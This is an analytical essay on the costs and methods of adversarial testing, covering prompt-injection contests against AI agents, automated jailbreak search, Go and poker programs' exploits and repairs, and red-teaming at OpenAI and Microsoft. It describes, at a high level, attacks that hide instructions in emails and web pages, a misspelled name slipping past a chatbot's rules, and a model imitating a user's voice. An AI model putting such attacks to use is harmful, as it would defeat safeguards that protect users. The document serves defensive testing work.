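The machine costs $40,000 more up front than human testing. With the better yield, it saves $2,000 per finding, so the totals are equal at 20 findings, when each method has cost $70,000. With the worse yield, the machine also costs more per finding, so it is always more expensive. It can eventually become the less expensive method only if its yield is better than 1 in 50,000, but the team has to decide whether to build it before knowing the yield.

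These are averages, and luck matters when findings are few. A tester who averages one finding per 50 attempts has a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing in the first 50, so a team that budgets for only 50 attempts will often get nothing. The chance of finding nothing in the first 100 is 13 per cent.

The machine's advantage is largest when a team repeats old attacks on a new version. At the invented prices, replaying 1,000 attacks costs $50 by machine and $50,000 by hand, whether a person or a machine wrote them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages to mislead AI agents. The researchers then selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran at least 2,449 of them on each of 15 models, two of which had not been in the contest. At five cents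 each, those roughly 39,000 trials would cost about $2,000.

### When the easy weaknesses run out

The formula assumes a constant yield, but yield falls as a tester starts finding the same weaknesses again. Suppose the human tester in the example could find 20 weaknesses in all, each equally easy to hit. The first costs $2,500. By the eleventh, half of the tester's successes expose known weaknesses, so a new one costs $5,000. The twentieth costs $50,000. Finding all 20 costs about $180,000 on top of the fixed cost, compared with $50,000 at a constant yield, and the last ten account for $146,000 of that $180,000. Real weaknesses are not equally easy to find, so the last ones cost even more.

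Automated searches also slow down. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) allowed a program up to 800 queries to find a working attack on each scenario, but its progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

In Dziemian's contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, at about 3 per cent overall, with no sign of running out. This is compatible with a falling yield, because the count excluded only exact duplicates and many successes were near copies of one another. One group of 63 attacks used the same template with small changes, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

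Findings also differ in severity, and a team that counts them all equally could build a machine that never recovers its higher fixed cost. Suppose half of the human tester's findings are serious but only a tenth of the machine's are. At the better machine yield, a serious finding then costs $5,000 by either method, so the machine saves nothing per serious finding to offset its fixed cost.

### Two older measurements

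In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues timed human attackers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their filter read short story excerpts and was supposed to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. Contractors tried to write injuries that the filter would accept. Some had a software tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

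| Average minutes per successful attack (95 per cent interval) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Filter after adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

These averages correspond to *a*/*y* in the formula, measured in minutes. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time per finding, and the tool reduced it by 35 to 41 per cent. The tool saved 7 minutes per attack on the original filter and 18 minutes on the improved one. If it had taken 200 hours to build (an invented figure), it would have saved that much time after about 1,700 successful attacks on the original filter, or about 670 on the improved one. Labellers confirmed more than 5,000 tool-assisted attacks, so the tool would have saved well over 200 hours.

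The timings don't show how serious the attacks were. The contractors tended to submit examples with borderline injuries, especially against the more robust filters, while Redwood's researchers used the same tool to produce more blatant ones. The researchers thought this was partly because they used different tricks, so the time needed to find a serious failure probably depended a lot on who was attacking.

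Redwood also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but the attempt failed. There was no automatic way to tell whether an attack had succeeded, and the model's attacks were too similar. A project that budgets for an automated adversary should allow for the chance that it will pay the fixed cost and get nothing useful.

Training an adversary can save far more time than it takes. The one that Uesato and colleagues built in 2018 made a simulated humanoid fall after 33 trials instead of 110,000. In the median case, finding a fall took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the adversary's network, instead of 77 hours. On the driving task, the time dropped from 2.7 hours to about 6 minutes, including training.

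The 70 minutes don't include the researchers' time or the cost of the network's training records, which the team already had but another project might have to pay for.

Measuring how often a system fails takes much more testing than finding one failure. Uesato and colleagues wanted an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. For the humanoid, this took 15,000 guided trials or 510,000 random ones. For the driving task, it took 750 guided trials or 11,000 random ones. A team should decide whether it needs a failure rate or a single failure before it sets the budget.

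Both studies are now out of date because language models can write the attacks. In the search program that Nasr and colleagues used, one model proposes changes to an attack and another scores each result from 1 to 10. The program uses the scores to track whether it is getting closer to a successful attack. Uesato's simulator didn't provide such a signal, and Redwood had no reliable way to produce one.

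### What testers are paid

Public pay figures are easier to find for penetration testers, who break into computer networks with the owner's permission, than for people who attack AI systems. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) cites average pay of $53.09 an hour, from the job site Indeed, and says that testing firms typically charge clients $100 to $300 an hour. The $50 for the invented attempt would buy almost an hour of an employee's time, before overheads, or 10 to 30 minutes from a firm. By this measure, a tester on staff looks much cheaper if there is enough work to fill the week.

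Red-teaming engagements vary too much in length to have a single price. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found engagements lasting from 30 minutes to two weeks.

Contests pay testers through prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The prize fund was $171,800, or about $86 per participant. In Dziemian's contest, 464 people competed for $40,000, also about $86 each. At the Indeed wage, $86 would buy a little over an hour and a half of work. Most contestants competed for practice, reputation or a small chance of a large prize, and no project could keep an expert for months on those terms.

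### Prices per attempt and per success

The prices that researchers have published cover different things:

- **Attacks on chat models.** *AMT-X* (2026) describes a program that attacks over several turns of conversation. An attack cost $0.067 on average, close to the invented five cents. About two thirds of that paid for running the models under attack, so testing a more expensive model would cost more.
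- **Network attacks by AI agents.** In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), agents attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice network at a cost of $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding. In the 2025 study that reported the Indeed wage, taking over one user account cost $17.47.

| | Spending counted | Per attempt | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Prizes | $0.10 | $2.77 |
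| Dziemian and colleagues | Prizes | $0.15 | $4.63 |
| *AMT-X* | Use of AI models | $0.067 | Not given |
| *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* | Use of AI models | Not given | $2.68–$3.63 |
| *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* | Use of AI models | Not given | $17.47 |

The table leaves out some of the costs of both methods, so it doesn't show that crowds are as cheap as machines. The contest figures exclude staff, the platform and the models. At *AMT-X*'s price for running the models under attack, 1.8 million attempts would add more than $80,000. The automated figures exclude the cost of building the programs. A success in a contest is also not necessarily a new weakness. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. If each strategy counted as one weakness, the prize money would come to about $1,500 per weakness, compared with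 $4.63 per success.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation* also estimates that a junior human tester would need 8 to 16 hours to cover the same network, which at $150 an hour would cost 10 to 21 times as much as the automated test. The paper calls this comparison illustrative, and that caution is justified because nobody timed a human tester and a network built to be broken into makes an automated attacker look better than it is.

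### Does automation succeed more often?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of human and automated testing. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to trick chatbots into revealing secrets, across 30 challenges on one platform. About 1 attempt in 51 succeeded overall, but that average is a poor guide to any single challenge. The success rate varied about 900-fold, from 28 per cent on the easiest challenge to 0.03 per cent on the hardest.

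Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for users who worked only by hand. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that built the platform, and they conclude that automation significantly outperforms manual work. It may well do so, but the comparison has several problems:

- It counts users who *eventually* solved a challenge, however many attempts they needed, so it doesn't give a yield.
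- If a user tried a script, gave up and then solved the challenge by hand, the result counts as automated.
- People chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may have been better attackers anyway.
- Some of the numbers don't fit together. The paper reports 868 automated sessions averaging 472.5 attempts, which would be about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset.

Mulla and colleagues found that manual solutions were usually faster. They acknowledge, however, that users had more reason to automate the hard challenges, since a challenge that someone can solve in two minutes is hardly worth a script.

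One of their examples shows why cheap attempts matter. A script got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th try, after a misspelled table name got past the chatbot's rules. At the invented prices, 614 attempts cost about $31 by machine and $30,700 by hand, though a person would probably have given up long before then.

People still did better in the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, which covered 29 scenarios that both a program and human contestants had attacked. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program, which might have done better with several fresh starts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A project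 that hired one of these three at random would therefore probably have hired someone who did worse than the program.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated testing by number of attempts, because automated attempts are much cheaper and human contestants range from experts to beginners. Cost per confirmed finding is a fairer measure, though few studies report it for both methods.

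### The cheapest way to raise yield

A team can sometimes get more successful attacks just by rewriting the tester's instructions. Feffer and colleagues made 45 versions of five real sets of instructions and gave each version to the same attacking program, which made 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions that named either a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also did better, and those with explicit definitions of harm did worse.

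Feffer and colleagues varied how specific the harm was, so their result on specificity is fairly solid for the models they tried. The effects of examples and definitions are less certain, because these came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The instructions were also written for people, but the attackers were programs. Still, a project could give its testers two versions of its instructions for a week each and compare the results, at almost no extra cost.

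### Costs that budgets leave out

With a language model, someone or something has to decide whether each answer counts as a failure. In Dziemian's contest, programs judged the 67,634 attempts that contestants submitted, and 8,648 passed. If people had spent five minutes on each attempt at the Indeed wage, judging would have cost about $300,000, more than seven times the prize fund. Because automated judges make mistakes, Nasr and colleagues had to bring in human judges when contestants appealed, and the 2025 agent contest had experts on call.

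Human judges also disagree more often about the cases that adversarial testing produces. At Redwood, two labellers disagreed on 0.4 per cent of ordinary story excerpts but on 10.2 per cent of adversarial ones, and each disagreement needed a third opinion.

Both human and automated testers raise false alarms. Redwood's contractors could submit an attack only if they believed it described an injury, but labellers agreed about only 46 per cent of the 1,492 hand-written examples in the training set. In the network study, one model cost $3.63 per confirmed finding with a structured set of tools and $8.26 with a direct prompt. The direct prompt cost more partly because the model pursued findings it had made up.

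Some findings are real but hard to reproduce. In Dziemian's contest, attacks that had beaten a model often failed when the researchers reran them on it. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recommends at least 30 runs of each combination of attacking model and target. It cites a cost of $0.30 to $0.60 per run, so 30 automated runs cost $9 to $18. Thirty repeats by hand would cost $1,500 at the invented price.

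To include false alarms in the formula, let *c* be the cost of checking one report and *t* the share of reports that turn out to be real. Each real finding then takes 1/*t* checks:

cost = *F* + *k* · (*a* / *y* + *c* / *t*)

Suppose a person must check each report, at $30 a check, and that half of the human tester's reports are real but only 1 in 20 of the machine's. The human tester's cost per finding rises slightly, from $2,500 to $2,560. The machine's cost per finding more than doubles, from $500 to $1,100, and it takes 28 findings instead of 20 for its total cost to fall to the human tester's. If only 1 in 100 of the machine's reports is real, its cost per finding is $3,500 and its total cost is always higher.

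Both human and automated testing take engineers' time, because someone has to set up a frozen version of the system, give the tester access and work out what each finding means. A good human tester does some of that interpretation, while a program may produce a thousand successful attacks without explaining any of them. An automated adversary also needs maintenance whenever the system's interface or defences change.

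**Strain on testers.** Redwood's contractors said the work was significantly more frustrating without the software tool. This is weak evidence, but it is plausible, because without the tool they spent 44 minutes on each success against the improved filter. A tester who fails all day may start submitting doubtful cases or leave, and a replacement has to learn the system. These problems would appear in the formula as a lower yield or a second fixed cost, usually too late to prevent them.

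Testing has to be paid for again when the system changes, because earlier findings go out of date. Gray Swan, the company behind both agent contests, held six rounds of its prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Old attacks are cheap to rerun, but finding new ones means going back to the contestants.

### A rule for dividing the budget

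A sensible rule is to start with a human tester and build an automated adversary only when it would save more than its fixed cost on the weaknesses still expected to be found. After that, the next dollar should go to whichever method has recently cost less per new, confirmed and serious weakness.

In the example with checking costs, the machine saves $1,460 per finding. Once the team has hired the tester, it can't recover that $20,000, so the savings have to cover the machine's full $60,000 cost. This takes 42 findings, including those from any later versions the team tests with the machine. A project that expects to release one version and find ten weaknesses should spend the money on more of the tester's time.

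The team can test the machine's yield with a rough prototype before paying for the finished version. At five cents each, 30,000 attempts cost $1,500. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a weakness, the prototype has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, but the chance falls to 26 per cent if the yield is 1 in 100,000. If the prototype finds nothing, the team has good reason to wait, although a finished version might still work.

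The team should set aside money for checking, and some of the tester's hours, before the machine runs, or its reports will sit unread.

A team that can use both human and automated testing but doesn't know which is better can split its running costs equally between them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided testing side by side, since this costs at most twice as much as using the better one alone. The same reasoning applies to the running costs of human and automated testing, but not to the cost of building the automated system.

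The rule depends on usable estimates of yield, and early estimates are very poor. If a tester makes 50 attempts and finds one weakness, the 95 per cent interval for the yield runs from about 0.05 to 10.6 per cent, so the cost per finding could be anywhere from $470 to $99,000. Changing the budget every week in response to figures like these would mean reacting to random variation.

The rule also fails when one undiscovered weakness matters more than all the others together. Neither method gets credit for such a weakness until someone finds it, so the rule will favour whichever method steadily finds moderate problems. A project that could fail catastrophically should reserve part of its budget for testing unlikely ideas and accept that this part will usually look wasteful.

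Finally, the rule treats the two methods as separate, although each can affect how much the other finds. Testers can use a hunch to direct the automated search, and a strange result from the search can give them a new idea. If the team cuts testers' hours because automated findings look cheaper, those findings may become more expensive a few months later, and the team won't be able to see why from its accounts.

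## Repairing a weakness and testing the repair

When a tester finds a weakness, the engineers have to work out its cause, because failures that look alike may need different repairs. Suppose a Go program overlooks a reply that would have saved its group. More search might find the reply if the program never examined it, but may only repeat the error if the program did examine it and its network misjudged the result. The engineers can check by playing the reply themselves and reading the program's win-rate estimate. DeepMind had no settled explanation for AlphaGo's error against Lee Sedol, so nobody could say which similar positions the later repair should have covered.

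### Choosing a repair and checking it

The smallest repair corrects a single case, for example by storing the right move for one position. It takes minutes, but an opponent may be able to avoid it by placing one stone differently. Training on a family of similar cases takes longer and helps only to the extent that the network generalises from them. The team can instead change the search, which leaves the network's error in place but makes the program more likely to detect it in time. It can also change the architecture, the internal layout of the network, but this usually means training again from the start.

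Some teams replace the whole program. After Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost a 13-day tournament to professionals, its developers scrapped it and started again, according to Communications of the ACM.

After any repair, the team should play the new version against the old one to see whether ordinary strength has dropped. Two equally strong versions should each win about half the games. The team needs about 800 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the new version's win rate to 45 per cent, so the games should be automated. The team should decide beforehand how large a drop it would accept, since a small loss of strength may be acceptable if the repair removes a serious weakness.

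After the repair, the tester attacks again. They replay the old exploit first because that takes little effort, then try variants of it, and finally try anything else they can think of.

### Libratus and its nightly repairs

Claudico's successor, Libratus, went through this cycle every day in January 2017. It played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players hold private cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to work out in advance, so Brown and Sandholm computed a strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes, as they explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

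A program can treat a $101 bet as $100 and lose almost nothing, but a $150 bet may need a quite different response from a bet of $100 or $200. Late in a hand, Libratus computed a new response to the exact bet. In the first two of the four betting rounds, it usually rounded the bet to the nearest size in its precomputed strategy, so an opponent could look for bet sizes where rounding made it play badly.

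Four poker professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Slashdot's *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players* quotes Chou as saying that they shared notes each day on weaknesses to exploit. They had some reason not to share, because $120,000 of the $200,000 prize fund depended on how far each player finished ahead of the worst of the four.

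At the end of each day, Libratus chose three of the bet sizes that its four opponents had used in the first betting round, giving priority to those that were both common and far from any size already in its strategy. Overnight it computed a strategy for each one, and by morning it added those whose calculations had settled. At no more than three a night, it made fewer than 60 additions in the whole match. Chou said that whenever the players found a weakness, it was gone the next day.

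Libratus relied on the professionals to repeat bets that seemed to work and didn't check which bets had made money, so it may have repaired some gaps that had cost it nothing. It also mostly didn't try to exploit the players' own mistakes, since doing so would have opened new weaknesses. The new strategies were meant to hold up against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm allowed one riskier kind of repair, which assumed that the opponent would use the new bet size, but Libratus played it only against someone who used that size most of the time.

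Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet, here $100). It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002.

The match doesn't show how much the nightly repairs contributed, because no unrepaired copy of Libratus played alongside. Libratus won about $12 a hand over the first 56,732 hands, for a lead of $693,531, and about $17 a hand after that. Successful repairs would produce such an increase, but the reported significance level implies that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

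The evidence for the change to the search is better. In a small poker game, Brown and Sandholm could calculate exactly how much a worst-case opponent would gain. That opponent gained 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand when the program rounded unfamiliar bets, and 119 when the program solved for the exact bet.

A related experiment shows that such a change can make a program easier to exploit. A simpler solving method, which assumes that the opponent follows the program's precomputed strategy, reduced exploitability from 91 to 6 in one small game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. A safer method, designed to leave the opponent no better off with any hand, reduced it in all three games tested. Testing only in the first game would have made the simpler method look like the better repair.

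Libratus was unusually easy to repair. Its developers knew before the match what caused this kind of weakness, the program could compute a good answer overnight, and each answer applied to one branch of the game. None of this is true of a Go program that misjudges a shape.

### KataGo and hand-picked positions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences against the ring attack, which captures a whole ring of KataGo's stones. They expected Go to be a favourable case. The program is far stronger than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and amateurs can easily learn how to stop the attack. They judged each defence by three standards:

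- A person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments that an all-knowing observer picks, should not be able to do consistently and substantially better than the program.
- Training an adversary that beats the program should take a lot of computing.
- The program should be able to correct its mistakes when it has more time to search.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions he wrote by hand to resemble the ring attack. As players online found other versions, he added those, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning.

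Adversaries that trained further against the repaired program could still beat it. One beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move. Another won 91 per cent at 512 visits with a new trick, the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

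In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. The gift attack won none of 200 games, so by the 3/*n* rule its win rate was below about 1.5 per cent. But another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring, beat the May 2024 version in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

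For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues made KataGo play the adversary itself. They started from the 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round, the network played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it could beat that adversary. The adversary then trained against the repaired network.

They chose this mixture after preliminary experiments. When self-play supplied 80 per cent or less of the training data, ordinary strength often fell sharply, and at 95 per cent or more the network learned the defence more slowly. They settled on 90 per cent, which required 82 per cent of the games to be self-play, because those games each produce twice as much data as the others. The final network lost 66 per cent of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits each. It was still far stronger than any human, so for most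 purposes this loss of strength would be acceptable if the repair worked.

The repaired network usually beat the adversaries it had faced, but the ninth adversary won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

Rounds five, six and eight had looked more successful because their adversaries did badly against the networks they trained against. A team that had stopped after one of those rounds might have declared the weakness fixed, but the ninth adversary could beat those networks too. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training, so their failures revealed little about the networks.

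Tseng and colleagues also trained adversaries without exposing them to the intermediate networks. One began from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had learned the ring attack. It still developed a form of ring attack that leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. A second adversary, which starts by passing for several moves, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096.

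### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play from the start to train a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly.

The result would have meant little if the transformer played badly, so the team measured its strength. They estimated from games against KataGo networks that its rating was just below the highest ever recorded for a human when it used 32,768 visits, and above that record when it used 65,536. It also played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS Go server and reached ninth place, but strong professionals rarely play there.

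They therefore paid two professionals to play it. Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, had 90 minutes for his game and lost. Ryan Li, a 4-dan, played two games with five minutes each and won the first by choosing the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had also misplayed this opening until Wu added positions from it to the training. The transformer had trained without those positions. Li avoided the opening in the second game, at the team's request, and lost.

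The transformer's record of two wins in three games slightly overstates its strength, because one win came after the team had ruled out a known weakness. Three games are also too few to measure strength, and the comparison with KataGo is better evidence. But in one game Li found a serious weakness that would not have shown up in a rating. It had come back because the team left out an old repair.

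The transformer didn't solve the ring problem. The original adversary, with no further training, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. A version of the adversary trained against the transformer won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. As the transformer got better at ordinary play during training, it also became easier for the original adversary to beat.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite work in which a network combining the two designs was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

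### What the attacks cost, and who could copy them

Tseng and colleagues measure computing in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day. They trained most of their adversaries by starting from an earlier one, so the table lists the computing for the new training first, then the total including the earlier training.

| Program attacked | New attack | Visits per move | Win rate | GPU-days, new / total | Copied by a person |
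|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,697 / 1,861 | Only when KataGo used one visit |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 / 4,476 | Yes, at 512 visits |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 293 / 3,671 | Yes, at 4,096 visits, against the December 2023 version |
| Nine rounds | Ring from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 1,005 / 7,337 | No attempt reported |
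| Nine rounds | Ring with many capturable stones | 512 | 81% | 1,237 / 1,401 | No attempt reported |
| Nine rounds | Ring after opening passes | 512 | 91% | 211 / 2,434 | No attempt reported |
| Transformer | Ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% | 409 / 2,632 | Yes, at 65,536 visits |

The May 2024 version of KataGo took about 41,500 GPU-days to train, and the new training for the large ring took 0.7 per cent of that. The transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train. Its adversary took nearly five times as long in total, although the new part of the adversary's training still took fewer GPU-days than training the transformer.

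Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original ring attack, tried four of the new attacks by hand after studying the game records. He found the attack on the transformer easiest. He needed three attempts to make the large ring work, but more than 20 for the ring with the fixed inner shape. He won with that one by disguising his last threat against the ring as an ordinary move with another purpose.

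He couldn't make the gift attack work at 256 or 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift move but not enough to find what follows, and a person can't balance the whole board that finely. The engineers can use this when they decide what to repair first, because an attack that only a program can carry out is a smaller threat in a human tournament than one that an amateur can learn from a few game records.

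### When the cause survives the repair

All but one of the attacks in the table use a ring. The repaired programs lose to rings of a different size, in a different place or with different stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can respond to each ring in the same way, by capturing the stones inside it before the opponent captures the ring. An amateur who knows this can stop the attacks virtually every time, so all three defences fail the first of Tseng and colleagues' standards.

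The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. If so, training on more examples of the same kinds will remove the known exploits but not their common cause. Convolution is unlikely to be that cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. They haven't tested this directly, and the fault might lie in deep learning more generally.

The team should keep some of the tester's variants of an exploit out of training and use them to test the repaired program. If the program handles the variants it trained on but loses to the others, it has probably memorised cases. Handling both is better evidence of a real repair, but a new tester may still find a variant that nobody thought of.

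Hiding the old reports from that tester can help them find new kinds of attack, but it can also make them miss stronger versions of old ones. In the KataGo work, most of the attacks that still won at high search came from adversaries built on an earlier successful adversary. The gift attack, the only one without a ring, came from an adversary that started before the ring attack existed. A project with two testers could give the old reports to only one of them.

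### Is a more expensive attack a gain?

The usual reply is that no defence stops every attack, but a defence is still worth having if it makes attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues agree that theirs did.

The nine rounds give the clearest support. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to reach a 97 per cent win rate against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The new adversary with the capturable stones levelled off at 4 per cent after 1,401 GPU-days. Over all nine rounds, training the defences took only 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the attacks, so each repair took little compute once the attack was known. Outside games, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a similar partial gain from training an attacking and a defending language model together, which reduced the success of three attack methods from 45–62 per cent to 7–25 per cent.

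But the defender has to know the attack before repairing it, and in the nine rounds the researchers supplied the computing for both sides. A real defender has to search for attacks or learn of them by losing. The attacker's extra work can also be small. Including inherited training, the large ring took about 1.7 times as much computing as the original attack, and anyone who already had the earlier adversary needed only the last 293 GPU-days. Someone who copies a published attack by hand needs almost no computing. The nine rounds also gave less protection to a program that searches little. At 256 visits, the newcomer was winning over 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo.

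Making a weakness harder to exploit is probably worthwhile where attackers have few resources and a single successful attack does little harm. If one successful attack would be catastrophic, a team should not consider the weakness repaired just because it is harder to exploit.

### Go programs since 2024

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the team didn't test them because it would have had to rework its attack software. Their results therefore don't show whether the current program is robust.

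A well-publicised human win doesn't settle it either. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, after studying it for months. The handicap gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the last game, which he won by 11.5 points with calm, territorial play. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap.

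This was a test of playing strength. Pelrine had used the ring attack to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine handicap stones, whereas Shin, a far stronger player, received two and lost a game. To find out whether KataGo's old weakness had gone, a player would have had to try the ring attack.

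## Testing language models with hired experts

People who test language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine whether an attack has worked. If a tester gets a model to explain how to grow a virus, somebody has to decide whether the explanation is accurate, whether it is dangerous, and whether the developer wanted the model to refuse. Testers can also type anything, so they have no list of legal moves to search.

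### Deciding what counts as a failure

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to test its major releases since 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that, after the testing, staff check whether an existing company policy covers each report. If none does, they have to write a new policy or change what they want the model to do. Testers of GPT-4o, for example, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice in spoken conversation. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voice.

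The result of a test can depend on how the developer scores refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's flagship model on 3 September, includes 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge. Astra got 63 per cent right, well below the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a warning level, but it declined to answer some questions fully. Counting every refusal as correct adds 16 questions and raises the score to 90 per cent. OpenAI used the higher figure, which seems right, since a model that refuses may still know the answer.

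Definitions matter just as much for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI rates a jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks and then by how much it damages the model's abilities. Considering the damage is sensible, because an attacker gains little from a model that can no longer give useful answers. But a jailbreak that works for only one narrow kind of request could get a low rating, so a report of no serious jailbreaks depends on what OpenAI counts as serious.

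Some failures show up only across many answers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's testers checked an image generator for gender bias. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary isn't enough to establish bias, so the testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Other failures are visible only to a specialist. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical and biological weapons. They brought in specialists on several projects because neither they nor a model could assess the risk.

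OpenAI's security experts had a similar role when they had Astra attack a widely used web browser. They supervised the attempt but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, which made the result weaker than it looked. An automatic check for a successful break-in would have passed the attack anyway. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

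Experts may not keep this advantage. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, people will need to know more to judge how risky an answer is. On 322 virology questions, 36 virologists averaged 22 per cent and Astra scored 56 per cent. Still, other virologists wrote and reviewed those questions, and each has a known answer. Judging a free-form plan that nobody has tried is harder. A version of Astra without the usual refusals gave the first full-credit answer that SecureBio had seen on one of its tests of dangerous biological skills. The nonprofit's expert reviewers weren't sure that the plan would work in practice.

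### Microsoft's staff testers

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Its members are Microsoft employees, but they only look for problems, and each product's own engineers fix what they find.

The team starts with a harm that a product might cause and works backwards to the ways it could happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model is much riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. The team also skips attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. For instance, a small model that can't read a certain encoding can't follow harmful instructions written in it.

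Their case studies cover very different kinds of failure:

- A model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused dangerous requests in writing, but was much easier to attack through pictures.
- A leading language model, connected to ordinary speech software, could run a spoken scam from start to finish.
- A video-processing service relied on an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

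The last of these is an old-fashioned security hole, and nobody would have found it by testing the language model alone.

Microsoft's testers also pose as ordinary users, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a model gives it to someone who did nothing to provoke it than when an attacker extracts it. A search for jailbreaks would miss these cases because the user isn't attacking anything. The team is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for telling an acceptable reply from a risky one.

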